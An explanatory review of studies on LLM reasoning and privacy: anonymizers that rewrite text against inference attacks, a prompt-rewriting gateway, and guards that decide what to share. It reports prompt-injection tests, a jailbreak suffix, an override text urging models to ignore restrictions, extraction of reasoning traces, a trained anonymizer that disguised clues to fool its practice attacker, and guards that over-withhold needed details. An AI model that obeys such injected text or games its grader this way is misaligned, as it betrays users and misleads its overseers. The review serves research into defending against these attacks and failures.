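The original procedure requires users to send their unedited text, including the facts they want to hide from strangers, to the company that runs the model. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to perform every role in the procedure on the user's computer. They trained it on records of GPT-4o carrying out the procedure on comments by invented people. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) kept the first stage of that training but replaced the second with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several rewrites of a text and learns from the ones that score best.

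Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, used small models without extra training and added a step that checks the attacker's guesses before the anonymizer acts on them. Yan and colleagues gave the anonymizer more detailed feedback: the words a model attends to most when it makes the inference, and a step-by-step account of how an attacker would reach it.

The table gives the attacker's accuracy, followed by a utility score from 0 to 1. The four studies used different attackers and often different texts, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

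| Study | No defense | Original procedure | New method | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 62.5% | 43.4%, 0.95 (with GPT-4o) | 39.1%, 0.93 after one round; 26.3%, 0.86 after three | Training, model size, number of rounds |
| Duan and colleagues | 44.4% | 19.5%, 0.73 (with Llama 3 8B) | 21.3%, 0.88 | Checking step, choice of model |
| Yan and colleagues | 67.6% | 37.1%, 0.92 (with GPT-3.5) | 26.9%, 0.81 | Type of feedback, choice of model |
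| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh | 62.0% | 36.5%, 0.88 (with Claude Haiku 4.5) | 26.0%, 0.82 | Training, number of rounds |

None of the four varied the anonymizer's reasoning budget. Kim and colleagues tried their training on Qwen3, a model family built for reasoning, and saw no clear advantage over Llama 3. But that comparison changes the whole model, and many of their test comments are a single sentence, which leaves little to reason about. Kim and colleagues suggest that reasoning might help more with longer texts.

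Training made a clearer difference. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4o's examples hid about as much as GPT-4o did in one round. Size also mattered, since versions with 3 or 4 billion parameters stopped improving after fewer rounds.

Yan and colleagues' results show how much the choice of rewriting model can matter. With GPT-4o as the attacker and GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, their feedback lowered the attacker's accuracy from 39.1% to 28.4%. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o in the original procedure, without the feedback, lowered it to 25.7%. Adding the feedback to GPT-4o brought no further improvement (26.7%), although on a second set of texts it lowered the attacker's accuracy from 41.9% to 33.9%.

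One of their tests bears more directly on reasoning. They gave the anonymizer, GPT-3.5, only the step-by-step account of the inference, without the list of words. The attacker's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 31.4%, while utility fell from 0.92 to 0.87. The written reasoning seems to have helped the anonymizer find what to change, but it also led to heavier editing.

Yan and colleagues also report accuracy below 5%, but they achieve it by appending a string of characters that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. Finding the string requires access to the model's token probabilities, so they could do this only for open models. The string removes no clues, so an attacker who deletes it can read whatever the rewriting left behind. The search for the string can take up to 10,000 steps, but this computation isn't reasoning.

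### More rounds hide more and cost meaning

In Kim and colleagues' main test, the second round lowered the attacker's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points and the third by 3.9. Utility fell by almost as much in the third round as in the second, so a defender who keeps adding rounds loses a similar amount of utility each time for a smaller gain in privacy.

In one of their examples, a comment about vending machines built into apartment walls reveals that its author lives in Japan. After five rounds, their model had turned it into "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places", which is safe but says too little to be worth posting.

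Rewriting also protects some traits much better than others. After three rounds, the attacker's accuracy on location fell from 46% to 1%, but its accuracy on age rose from 41% to 46%. Kim and colleagues wrote 500 harder texts in which the clues lie in the overall story rather than in a few telling words. On these, accuracy on location fell from 89% to 26%, on age from 92% to 70%, and on education only from 85% to 74%. An anonymizer can replace a single detail, such as a noon gun, more easily than it can hide an age that the whole story implies.

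The utility scores understate how much meaning is lost in rewriting. All four studies average separate scores for readability, preserved meaning and the absence of invented details, so a fluent sentence that invents nothing but keeps none of the original meaning would score about 0.67. On the 500 harder texts, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's model at its most private setting held the attacker to 33% accuracy with a utility of 0.71, but its meaning score was 0.36.

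An anonymizer of this kind must contain a working attacker, and most of the defender's computation is spent running it. In Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's measurements, rewriting a text took 0.64 seconds, while a full round that included attacking the result took 13.8 seconds.

### Needless edits and disguised clues

A defender who reasons badly can damage the text. When Duan and colleagues ran the original procedure on Llama 3 8B, the model repeatedly flagged what they call ghost leaks, inferences that are imaginary or too weak to matter. The anonymizer then edited the text to prevent them. In one case, a data scientist in Dublin had joked that their sitting room resembled NASA's control centre, and the anonymizer changed this to "the space I'm in now closely resembles a space".

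In their checking step, the same model rates each inference as high, medium, low or invalid. On the Reddit conversations in the table, the anonymizer acts only on inferences rated high or medium and stops when none remain. Five people compared the results with those of the original procedure and preferred the checked version 88% of the time. Checking also raised utility from 0.83 to 0.92 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, so small models aren't the only ones that edit too much.

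This is the closest any of the four studies came to giving the same anonymizer a larger token budget. The checks raised token use per text from about 18,200 to 31,200. They improved utility, but the attacker became slightly more accurate, at 21.3% instead of 19.5%. The result still favors the defender if the rewritten text must keep a certain level of utility, because without the checks, the anonymizer would have to undo some of its edits to reach that level. On a second dataset, of posts about health conditions, the checks lowered the attacker's accuracy from 15.9% to 11.4% and raised utility from 0.82 to 0.86. But the extra tokens went to a new step in the procedure, and Duan and colleagues didn't test whether longer reasoning in the existing steps would have worked as well.

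Knowing the true answer can also make a defender less effective. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh first considered penalizing their model only when a practice attacker guessed a trait correctly. They report that the model then learned to keep the clue and reword it just enough to mislead that attacker, but a stronger attacker could still recover the trait. They instead penalized the model for every confident guess the attacker made, right or wrong, so that it would have to remove the clue.

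On the harder texts, the stronger attacker was right 43.0% of the time under the first scheme and 37.7% under the second, but the first scheme preserved more utility, at 0.84 against 0.77. Combining accuracy and utility with the researchers' formula for the overall trade-off gives almost the same result for both schemes, 0.28 and 0.29. The evidence for disguised clues is therefore weaker than the accuracy figures alone suggest, but the nurse's post illustrates the risk. If the attacker had guessed only Vancouver after the first round, the nurse might have stopped and left the coffee order in.

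### A privacy gateway with a written codebook

People may also want to rewrite their prompts before sending them to commercial chatbots, since the companies that run the chatbots may keep a record. Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, designed a gateway that rewrites prompts before they leave an organization's own systems. The title refers to a test that the UK's data protection regulator uses to judge whether a competent person with access to the internet, public records and AI tools could identify someone from the material.

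Their gateway has a model apply this test using a codebook of written rules that the researchers derived from European data protection law and German trade secret law. The rules separate details that identify someone on their own, such as a full name, from details that do so only in combination. For example, thousands of people live in Berlin and have children, whereas the lead engineer on a named project at a named company is easy to find. For combinations, the model has to consider what a journalist could find on professional networking sites and in company records.

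The target is that at least five real people or organizations could plausibly fit the rewritten prompt. If $p$ is the original prompt, $p'$ the rewrite, $\Delta$ the loss of meaning and $k$ the number of people or organizations that fit, the task is to

$$\text{minimize } \Delta(p, p') \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(p') \ge 5$$

An attacker who finds all five equally likely candidates has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. The attacker might still learn something sensitive. If a prompt mentions an illness, the rewrite may leave the illness in and hide only who has it. Grötzner and Tippe accept this to get a useful answer.

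The model first drops sensitive details that the request doesn't need. It then tries to replace the others with consistent fictional ones, so that Project Titan becomes Project Atlas. If that won't work, it makes the detail more general, changing the University of Oxford to a leading UK university, for example. It blanks out a detail only as a last resort. Finally, it rereads the whole prompt for combinations of details that still identify someone.

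Grötzner and Tippe ran the gateway with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 127 test prompts and compared it with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that searches for known patterns and named entities. The table shows the share of sensitive information each removed.

| Type of information | Cases | Gateway | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, stated directly | 38 | 100% | 53% |
| Personal data, inferable from context | 25 | 87% | 16% |
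| Health, religion and similar, stated directly | 11 | 100% | 61% |
| Health, religion and similar, inferable from context | 10 | 95% | 20% |
| Trade secrets, stated directly | 39 | 98% | 29% |
| Trade secrets, inferable from context | 13 | 90% | 3% |

The researchers' main claim is that the gateway neutralized 90% of trade-secret risks, while pattern matching neutralized under 5%. These figures come from the last row, which covers 13 cases. If the gateway had neutralized 12 of the 13, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from 64% to nearly 100%. The gap between the two tools is still far too large to be chance. Internal project names follow no pattern that Presidio could match. In one prompt, Presidio missed the name of a confidential project and flagged part of a line of code as a web address.

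A bigger limitation is that nobody tried to identify a person or company from the rewritten prompts, whereas the four earlier studies at least ran an attack on every rewrite. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether its own rewrites counted as neutralized, by a majority vote over five runs. A human expert labeled the same prompts and rarely disagreed about the rewritten ones, so the scores probably weren't just a result of the model's bias toward its own rewrites.

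### What the correlation of 0.985 measures

Grötzner and Tippe's abstract also states that the gateway's effectiveness rises with the number of reasoning tokens, with a correlation of 0.985, and concludes that privacy is "a compute-bound task". If that were right, it would be some of the best evidence that a larger reasoning budget helps defenders.

The results section doesn't support this claim. The figure of 0.985 is the correlation, across the 127 test prompts, between the number of reasoning tokens and the time the gateway took. It doesn't measure how well the gateway protected anyone. Prompts took 14 seconds on average, and those with longer reasoning traces took longer, as they would for a model doing any other task.

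In the paper's rough comparison of tokens with effectiveness, the gateway did worse on the prompts where it used more tokens. The test set included 27 prompts that the researchers had made especially difficult, such as long requests for career advice. The gateway used an average of 1,974 tokens on these, compared with 991 on the rest. Yet it removed only 82% of the personal data that a reader could infer from context in the difficult prompts, and all of it in the others. Difficult prompts probably cause both longer traces and more failures, so this result doesn't mean that reasoning backfires.

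Grötzner and Tippe can't separate the two, because they used one model and never varied its reasoning budget. Performance on privacy tasks may well be limited by compute, but their correlation isn't evidence of that.

They also point to their tests of three small versions of Google's Gemma 3, with at most 12 billion parameters, on an ordinary gaming graphics card. These models showed essentially no agreement beyond chance when recognizing health information and similar data from context. Because this is a comparison between models, it shows that the task needs a capable model but not that it needs a longer reasoning trace.

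### Where rewriting falls short

The advantage of attacking a draft in private depends on having a good enough private model. If only a large commercial model can do the job, the user has to reveal the text to one company to hide it from others.

Grötzner and Tippe's small models failed, while those trained by Kim and colleagues and by Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh did well, but the tasks were different. The trained models hide eight fixed traits and learned from examples of that task. Under the codebook, a model without such training has to notice any combination of details that might identify any person or company. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh note that they haven't tested their model on other traits, such as health or political views. Success on the narrower task may not carry over to new texts either. Duan and colleagues trained a model with Kim and colleagues' published recipe and tested it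 on their Reddit conversations, where its utility score was only 0.46.

The target of five plausible candidates is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the model estimates the number from memory instead of counting people. One test prompt described a PhD student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity and had a particular publication history. The model estimated that at least five people fit and left the details in. Two human experts couldn't agree whether the true number was more than five or just one. Longer reasoning might produce a more careful estimate, but a search of university websites would probably settle the matter faster, and the gateway doesn't search. It also treats each prompt separately and ignores writing style, so it could miss someone who reveals a little in each of several messages.

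Some texts stop being useful without their identifying details. Grötzner and Tippe call this the semantic coupling limit, a point in technical work where strong privacy and high utility are incompatible. In their main example, a user needs help activating a program called PhotoMaster Pro X and quotes the error code. The gateway changes the program's name to ImageEditor Ultimate but keeps the code, which is specific to PhotoMaster Pro X, so the chatbot can offer only generic advice.

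This example doesn't really establish a limit. The sensitive part of the prompt was the license key, which the gateway had already removed. The name of a commercial program would rarely identify one of its users. Grötzner and Tippe describe the change as "an error of prioritization", which better reasoning could have avoided.

Another of their test prompts is a more convincing example. The user wanted career advice that depended on a particular paper the user had published. Anyone can look up who wrote the paper, but removing it would change the question. The gateway left it in. More reasoning could help a model recognize this conflict and warn the user, but the model still could not write a version that keeps the paper and hides its author.

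Such losses are common even with a capable model. Human coders compared the chatbot's answers to the original and rewritten prompts, and found that the gateway made 33% of the answers less useful, including 18% where it destroyed something essential. Presidio did worse overall, at 43% and 22%. On invented prompts that the researchers had filled with sensitive details, however, the gateway seriously damaged 28% of the answers and Presidio 16%, partly because Presidio left so many of the details in place.

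## The case that reasoning makes a guard more discreet and harder to manipulate

Unlike an anonymizer, a guard decides what to share each time a task requires sharing information, so it can consider who is asking and why.

Much of the research on guards relies on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, sharing information doesn't harm privacy if it fits the norms of the setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms of the exchange (the "transmission principle"), such as confidentiality or consent.

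Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the example of an assistant booking a medical appointment, which should tell the clinic the patient's name and relevant history but not unnecessary insurance details. A list of forbidden topics can't capture this distinction. An assistant booking a restaurant normally shouldn't share the user's medical history, but the kitchen needs to know about a nut allergy. Limiting which files the assistant can open doesn't fully solve the problem either, because one email may mention both the allergy and an unrelated diagnosis.

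*It Takes Two* (2026) defines the ideal guard formally:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid A, D, T) = \pi(\cdot \mid A, T)$$

Here $T$ is the task, $A$ is the information the task requires, $D$ is the information the guard should withhold, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible response. An ideal guard responds exactly as it would if $D$ weren't in its files. As with a deleted clue, an attacker could then learn nothing about $D$ beyond what $A$ reveals, however much it reasoned.

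### Teaching a guard what to share

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) argue that judging what to share is a form of reasoning, so models should do it better if they think it through first. Lan (2026) gives the details in a dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*. The researchers first prompted the model to decide, before answering, whether sharing each personal detail is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate.

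They then trained models to do this. GPT-4 wrote about 700 invented tasks, each with some details that the task required and others that the model should withhold. The model attempted each task several times, and reinforcement learning favored the attempts with the highest reward:

$$R = \frac{\text{required details shared}}{\text{all required details}} - \frac{\text{restricted details shared}}{\text{all restricted details}}$$

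Suppose an event booking requires a name, a date and the number of guests, while the user's finances and medical history are restricted. A response that includes all three required details and the medical history scores $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. Sharing nothing and sharing everything both score 0, so the guard gains nothing by refusing every request.

On a small set of new tasks, training raised the share of responses with every required detail and no restricted ones from 30% to 48% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 24% to 73% for Mistral 7B.

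The researchers also tested the models on PrivacyLens, which contains 493 scenarios based on privacy regulations, research and crowdsourced norms (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026). In each scenario, the model has to finish a task, such as replying to an email, without telling the recipient anything they shouldn't know. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model leaked sensitive information and its helpfulness score from 0 to 3.

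| Model | Original | With the reasoning prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9%, 1.78 | 28.8%, 1.17 | 31.1%, 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3%, 1.99 | 44.8%, 2.13 | 33.7%, 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2%, 1.05 | 21.3%, 1.29 | 18.5%, 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9%, 2.37 | 42.8%, 2.27 | 33.9%, 2.30 |

Much of the prompt's apparent success with Mistral came from making the model less helpful. Among Mistral's helpful responses, those scoring 2 or 3, the prompt lowered leakage only from 52.1% to 46.6%. Training lowered it to 29.6% without making the model less helpful. After training, Llama's overall leakage barely changed, but leakage among its helpful responses fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

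Training changes the model, so these gains don't show what a larger reasoning budget would do. The researchers didn't compare their guard with one trained to answer without reasoning first, so some of the improvement may come from practice at withholding information. The effect of the training may also be fragile, since *Privacy Collapse* reports that later fine-tuning for harmless purposes can break a model's ability to judge what to share.

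### What the guard reasons about

Turning on general-purpose reasoning seems to do little to make a model more discreet. Without the prompt about disclosure, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaked in 30.4% of PrivacyLens scenarios with its reasoning mode off and 32.0% with it on. With the prompt, it leaked in 23.1% with reasoning off and 20.1% with it on. The prompt clearly reduced leaks, but the differences between the two modes are small enough to be chance.

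Microsoft found something similar with PrivacyChecker, a prompt that makes a model list each flow of information in a task and decide whether to allow it. With the checker, the share of scenarios in which the model leaked information fell from 36% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace.

Microsoft also tested OpenAI's o3 in a live version of the benchmark, where the model acts through tools such as Gmail. In tasks with two tools, o3 with a general instruction to be discreet leaked 17.4% of the time on the static benchmark and 24.3% in the live one. With the checker, it leaked about 7% of the time in both. In live tasks with three tools, however, o3 still leaked 16.7% of the time with the checker.

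Models built for long reasoning can start with lower scores than ordinary models. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama gave perfect responses to 20% of the invented tasks before the privacy training and 45% after it, compared with 38% and 62% for ordinary Llama. Lan suspects that DeepSeek's training favored science and code over everyday situations.

More recently, researchers have tried to teach models judgment rather than caution. Franchi, Choksi and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on social norms drawn from fiction. When the models learned by imitating examples, they got better at noticing that privacy was at stake and shared less, but their judgments became no more accurate. Reinforcement learning grounded in the norms gave the best score on a test of legal compliance and the closest match to people's privacy expectations.

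*It Takes Two* addresses a weakness in Lan and colleagues' reward, which combines helpfulness and discretion in a single number. In the newer method, the model explains why it should share or withhold each detail. It then acts as two teachers, one given the reasons for sharing and the other given the reasons for withholding. Training moves the guard toward responses that are likely under both teachers, and the resulting guards outperformed those trained with the single reward. Much of the extra reasoning takes place during training rather than at inference time.

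### More reasoning against manipulated inputs

A guard also has to resist attempts to trick it. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini do this. They varied how long each model reasoned and, in most tests, how much effort the attacker put in. They didn't train the models against the attacks or warn them what to expect.

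Many of the tests used arithmetic. The model had instructions to ignore a marked section of the prompt, and the attacker filled that section with text meant to produce a wrong answer.

| Task | What the attacker had more of | Effect of more reasoning by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, with misleading examples | Length of the planted text | Attack success fell toward zero at every length |
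| Arithmetic, with input optimized using the model's internals | Optimization steps or optimized tokens | Success usually fell, but enough optimized tokens still worked well |
| Answering questions from a web page | Planted instructions | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Refusing harmful requests | Attempts at rewording | Little change, and the attacker soon succeeded |

The researchers attribute the last result to ambiguous rules. If an attacker removes the harmful intent from a request and asks for general information, answering may not break the rules. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but doesn't settle what a vague one means.

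Unusually long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At most effort settings, the attack succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in a loop. Attackers can try to cause such loops. They can also try to make the model reason less, which worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* uses budget forcing to extend the main result to smaller open models. The result holds there provided that attackers can't see the reasoning trace.

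These experiments come closer than most to the two-sided test that the offense-defense balance requires, because they vary the resources of both the attacker and the model. They show that the attacker needs more resources as the model reasons longer, but not whether the attacker's resources must grow faster than the model's, since the model uses reasoning and the attacker uses planted text or attempts.

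### Why some models gain more than others

Extra reasoning helped much less with images. Attackers had altered a set of photographs to make models misidentify their contents. A version of o1 that can read images misidentified 46% of them, and still misidentified 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

One explanation is the "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis", or RICH, which McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. It holds that extra computation helps more when the manipulated input resembles what the model saw in training. A model that misreads an input can't recover the right answer by reasoning. In one example, a vision model with no special training described an altered photograph of a waterbird as a person swimming. Claude then had to identify the subject from that description, and more reasoning didn't help.

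To test the hypothesis, the researchers compared three related vision models with different amounts of training on manipulated images. They repeated a defensive instruction up to five times and counted the steps an attacker needed to find an alteration that worked. The count rose from 25 to 63 for the model with the most training, but only from 6 to 7 for the model with none. For the model in between, it rose from 19 to 27 when the alterations were smaller and closer to those in its training.

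Repeating an instruction uses more computation but isn't reasoning, so the researchers also used budget forcing on a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5. Thousands of extra tokens made the model much more accurate on altered images, but only after the researchers had trained the part that processes images to withstand the alterations.

The test of step-by-step reasoning on 200 altered photographs is less convincing. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for the untrained model and by 9.5 and 11 points for the other two. Only the last two gains were statistically significant, but with so few photographs, the differences between the three could easily be due to chance.

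### From manipulated inputs to private data

Neither Zaremba and colleagues nor McDonald and colleagues tested whether a model could protect personal information. Their results should apply best to a guard with an explicit rule, such as sharing medication history only with the user's doctor. They are weaker evidence about contextual integrity, where the guard often has to work out the rule, because extra reasoning failed against manipulation when the rules were ambiguous.

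*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey et al., 2025) tested whether models follow an explicit rule to reveal a secret only to users who give the right password. Across 500 scenarios, turning on reasoning made little difference. Qwen3 14B answered authorized users correctly 92% of the time instead of 89%, while Qwen3 8B got worse by more than seven points and revealed the password more often.

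This counts against the case that reasoning helps guards, but the researchers limited reasoning models to 400 tokens per response, which may have cut the reasoning short. When Green and colleagues forced guards to reason for up to 1,050 tokens, the guards' final answers became more private.

Sam and colleagues also tried a standard text that urges the model to ignore its restrictions. The share of unauthorized users that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned away fell from 100% to 40%. OpenAI's o4-mini still turned them all away, but also refused most users who gave the right password. Only o3 handled both groups as well as before. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't ensure that a guard resists manipulation or stays useful while resisting it.

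Sam and colleagues recommend letting ordinary software check passwords. This points to a gap in the case for guards, since a simple program can often enforce a rule that is clear enough for a model to apply reliably. A guard's reasoning is most valuable when the norms are unclear, which is also where the evidence that it withstands manipulation is weakest. Reasoning may help most when a guard has to apply clear rules to messy material, such as recognizing that an instruction hidden in an email didn't come from the user.

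### Every attempt has to get past the guard

A guard can reason about each request, and reason longer when the data are especially sensitive, while a manipulator still has to find an input that works. Someone analyzing public posts might succeed by reasoning alone, but a manipulator has nothing to analyze unless the guard reveals something, and each new attempt gives the guard another chance to refuse.

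Zaremba and colleagues measured this advantage with 40 human testers, who tried to make o1-preview break its content rules without knowing how long it was reasoning. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, although the three middle levels all took about 16. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

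If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those averages would mean about 9% per attempt at the lowest reasoning level and 4% at the highest. An attacker with ten attempts would succeed 61% of the time at the lowest level and 36% at the highest. With a hundred attempts, they would succeed about 99% of the time even at the highest level. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably do better. Reasoning therefore protects a guard much more when attackers have a limited number of attempts.

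Repeating a prompt can expose more private information even when nobody is trying to trick the guard. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes research in which GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% with one task to 9.6% with 40 tasks. They reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different details on different runs. A manipulator may therefore only need to repeat a request to get private details from such an inconsistent guard.

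## The objection that a guard's reasoning exposes what it protects

A guard can write down the fact it is protecting while reasoning, even if its answer doesn't reveal it. Suppose a restaurant's booking system asks a personal assistant for its user's age. The assistant reasons that the user is 34, that a restaurant doesn't need to know this, and that it should decline. The reasoning trace now contains the age. Some services display traces, companies may keep them in logs, and an outsider may be able to trick the model into repeating them.

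Attackers don't have this problem. Someone using a model to find out where a stranger lives has no secret to protect in the trace, and an author who rewrites a post at home can delete the anonymizer's trace before publishing. A guard, however, reasons over private data while dealing with people who shouldn't have it. If the objection is right, a larger reasoning budget creates a risk for guards that attackers don't face.

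### More private answers, less private traces

Green and colleagues tested 13 open models, ranging from 8 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. The first is their test with 20 invented people. The second, AgentDAM, measures whether a model reveals private information while carrying out tasks on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites.

The reasoning models were usually more useful than the ordinary models they were built on, but not reliably more private. On the first benchmark, Qwen2.5 32B avoided inappropriate disclosures in 95% of its answers, while s1.1, a reasoning model built on it, did so in only 68%. On AgentDAM, s1.1 did slightly better than Qwen, at 91% against 88%. The models in these comparisons differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

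The budget experiment held the model fixed. The researchers ran three reasoning models on 640 prompts from the first benchmark, three times each. When they raised the budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy of the answers improved by 9.85 percentage points on average. Over the same range, the share of traces containing at least one private detail rose by 12.35 points.

The models also became less useful. The share of appropriate details they disclosed fell by 7.8 points for R1-Qwen-14B and 3.5 points for R1-Llama-70B, but barely changed for QwQ-32B. The guards became more cautious about sharing anything, without getting better at judging what to share. Budget forcing itself may explain some of this, since repeatedly prompting a model to reconsider may eventually make it reverse a decision to share something.

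A reasoning trace that contains private data does no harm if nobody sees it, so the researchers also studied how traces become visible. The models put some of their reasoning into the answer 5.55% of the time on average, and s1 did so 26.4% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly declined to give a user's age, then started reasoning again in the answer and wrote that the user was 41.

Outsiders can also ask for the trace. The researchers added an instruction telling the model to repeat its reasoning, and compared the results with those of an attack on the prompt, which also contains the user's data. In 24.7% of cases on average, the attack on the reasoning revealed at least one private detail that the attack on the prompt had not. This is the right comparison because a trace adds to the danger only if it reveals something an attacker couldn't have got from the prompt.

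### Why instructions to use placeholders failed

Green and colleagues told the models to write placeholders instead of personal details in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained real private data.

To find out why, the researchers labeled 100 of the leaking traces by hand. About three-quarters of the leaks were what they call recollection. For example, a model asked for the user's age first writes that the user is 34 and only then considers whether to share it. Another 16.5% of the leaks involved several details at once, and in 6.8% the model referred to the user by name. They compare this to being told not to think of a pink elephant.

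Leaks in answers had different causes. The most common, at 39.8%, was a misunderstanding of what the situation called for. In 10.9% of cases, the model shared a detail simply because someone had asked for it. Longer reasoning can plausibly correct these mistakes, but it does not stop a model from copying the age into the first sentence of its trace. That would explain why answers and traces moved in opposite directions.

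The models may not need the copies in their traces. In another test, the researchers changed details in the trace, such as "Female" to "Woman", but left the original in the prompt. Most models tended to use the prompt's version in their answers. But when the researchers replaced every private detail in the trace with a placeholder before the model answered, utility fell by 8.1 points on average, while privacy improved by only 3.1. Utility fell by just two points for QwQ-32B and rose by five for DeepSeek-R1, the two models whose answers depended least on their traces.

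Models may ignore the placeholders because developers train them to follow instructions in their answers but not in their reasoning. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*. On a standard test, Qwen3 8B followed 87% of instructions in its answers but only 39% in its reasoning traces. The researchers trained six small models on instructions unrelated to privacy, such as reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. They also gave each model separate sets of trained adjustments for writing the trace and the answer.

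Privacy scores, which covered both traces and answers, rose by about 22 points on average on two benchmarks, and by 51.9 points for Qwen3 14B on one of them. Because the training contained no privacy examples, this is good evidence that poor control over the trace causes much of the leakage. It also suggests that developers can reduce the leakage, although Puerto and colleagues found that some of the gains came with lower task performance.

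### Whether every extra token is another chance to leak

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* offers a general argument for why longer traces should expose more. A trace that has revealed a secret by its hundredth token has still revealed it by its thousandth, so adding tokens can never lower the chance that a secret appears somewhere in the trace. If every token also carries at least some small probability $p$ of revealing the secret, then for a trace of $L$ tokens

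$$\Pr(\text{leak}) \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

The table shows how quickly this grows. The probability of 1 in 10,000 per token is purely illustrative.

| Length of trace | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 175 tokens | 1.7% |
| 1,050 tokens | 10% |
| 16,000 tokens | 80% |

The first step of the argument is sound, but a constant risk per token fits the evidence from Green and colleagues poorly. The three models in their budget experiment put private data in about 54% of traces on the full benchmark, and their traces averaged about 350 tokens when no budget was set. If the risk per token were constant, roughly 32% of traces would contain leaks at 175 tokens and 90% at 1,050, a rise of 58 points. The measured rise was about 12 points. Recollection explains the difference, because much of the risk comes early, when the model restates what someone has asked for. On this evidence, most of a guard's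 exposure comes from reasoning at all, and a smaller part comes from reasoning longer.

In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They gave six models 11 kinds of personal details, from names to credit card numbers, then asked the models to repeat them despite a policy against doing so. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average leakage rate from 52.3% to 86.3%. When the researchers varied the limit on reasoning tokens from 0 to 1,035, leakage in most models jumped as soon as any reasoning was allowed and then stayed level.

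OpenAI's o3 was the exception, with leakage rising from almost nothing at 138 tokens to 53% at 1,035. The researchers attribute this to small budgets that often cut o3 off before it had finished, so the increase may be due more to o3 completing its responses than to longer reasoning.

The 34-point jump also overstates the effect of reasoning alone. The step-by-step prompt included instructions to recall the earlier conversation and explain how the model reached the answer, while the plain prompt was only a request for the information. The person asking had also supplied the details in the first place, so repeating them broke the policy but revealed nothing to a stranger.

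*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* reports the steepest effects, from experiments on 12 open models with reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. More reasoning improved robustness when only the final answers were scored. QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%, and from protecting a secret key about 60% of the time to about 80%. But robustness fell as the budget grew when the reasoning trace was scored, a pattern the paper calls an inverse scaling law. For R1-Qwen-14B, it dropped from about 90% to below 20% against planted instructions, and by roughly 60% in the test with secret keys.

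Part of the decline reflects the starting point, since a trace cut off at 100 tokens has little room for a mention of anything. The trace also matters more in the secret-key test than in the planted-instruction test. Someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change what the model finally does, so it hardly matters if the instruction comes up in the trace but doesn't affect the answer. But a secret key that appears in a visible trace has leaked, even if it isn't in the answer.

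### Counting answers and traces together

An assistant can also infer private facts about its own user. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* gives the example of an employee who asks for help with an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact entry showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It infers that the employee may be looking for a new job and includes this in a report to the employee's manager.

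The benchmark contains 1,000 invented tasks of this kind, in which no single source reveals the secret. Turning reasoning on lowered the average rate at which four models revealed the secret in their answers from 89.4% to 81.4%. With reasoning on, the rates for individual models ranged from 79.3% to 82.9%. The secret appeared in 82.4% of reasoning traces. Out of 4,000 pairs of traces and answers, 440 leaked it only in the trace, 402 only in the answer and 2,855 in both. In total, 92.4% of pairs leaked the secret, slightly more than the 89.4% of answers that leaked it without reasoning.

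Reasoning did make privacy instructions more effective. Three instructions to limit disclosure reduced answer leakage to between 86.7% and 88.0% with reasoning off, and to between 69.8% and 73.3% with reasoning on.

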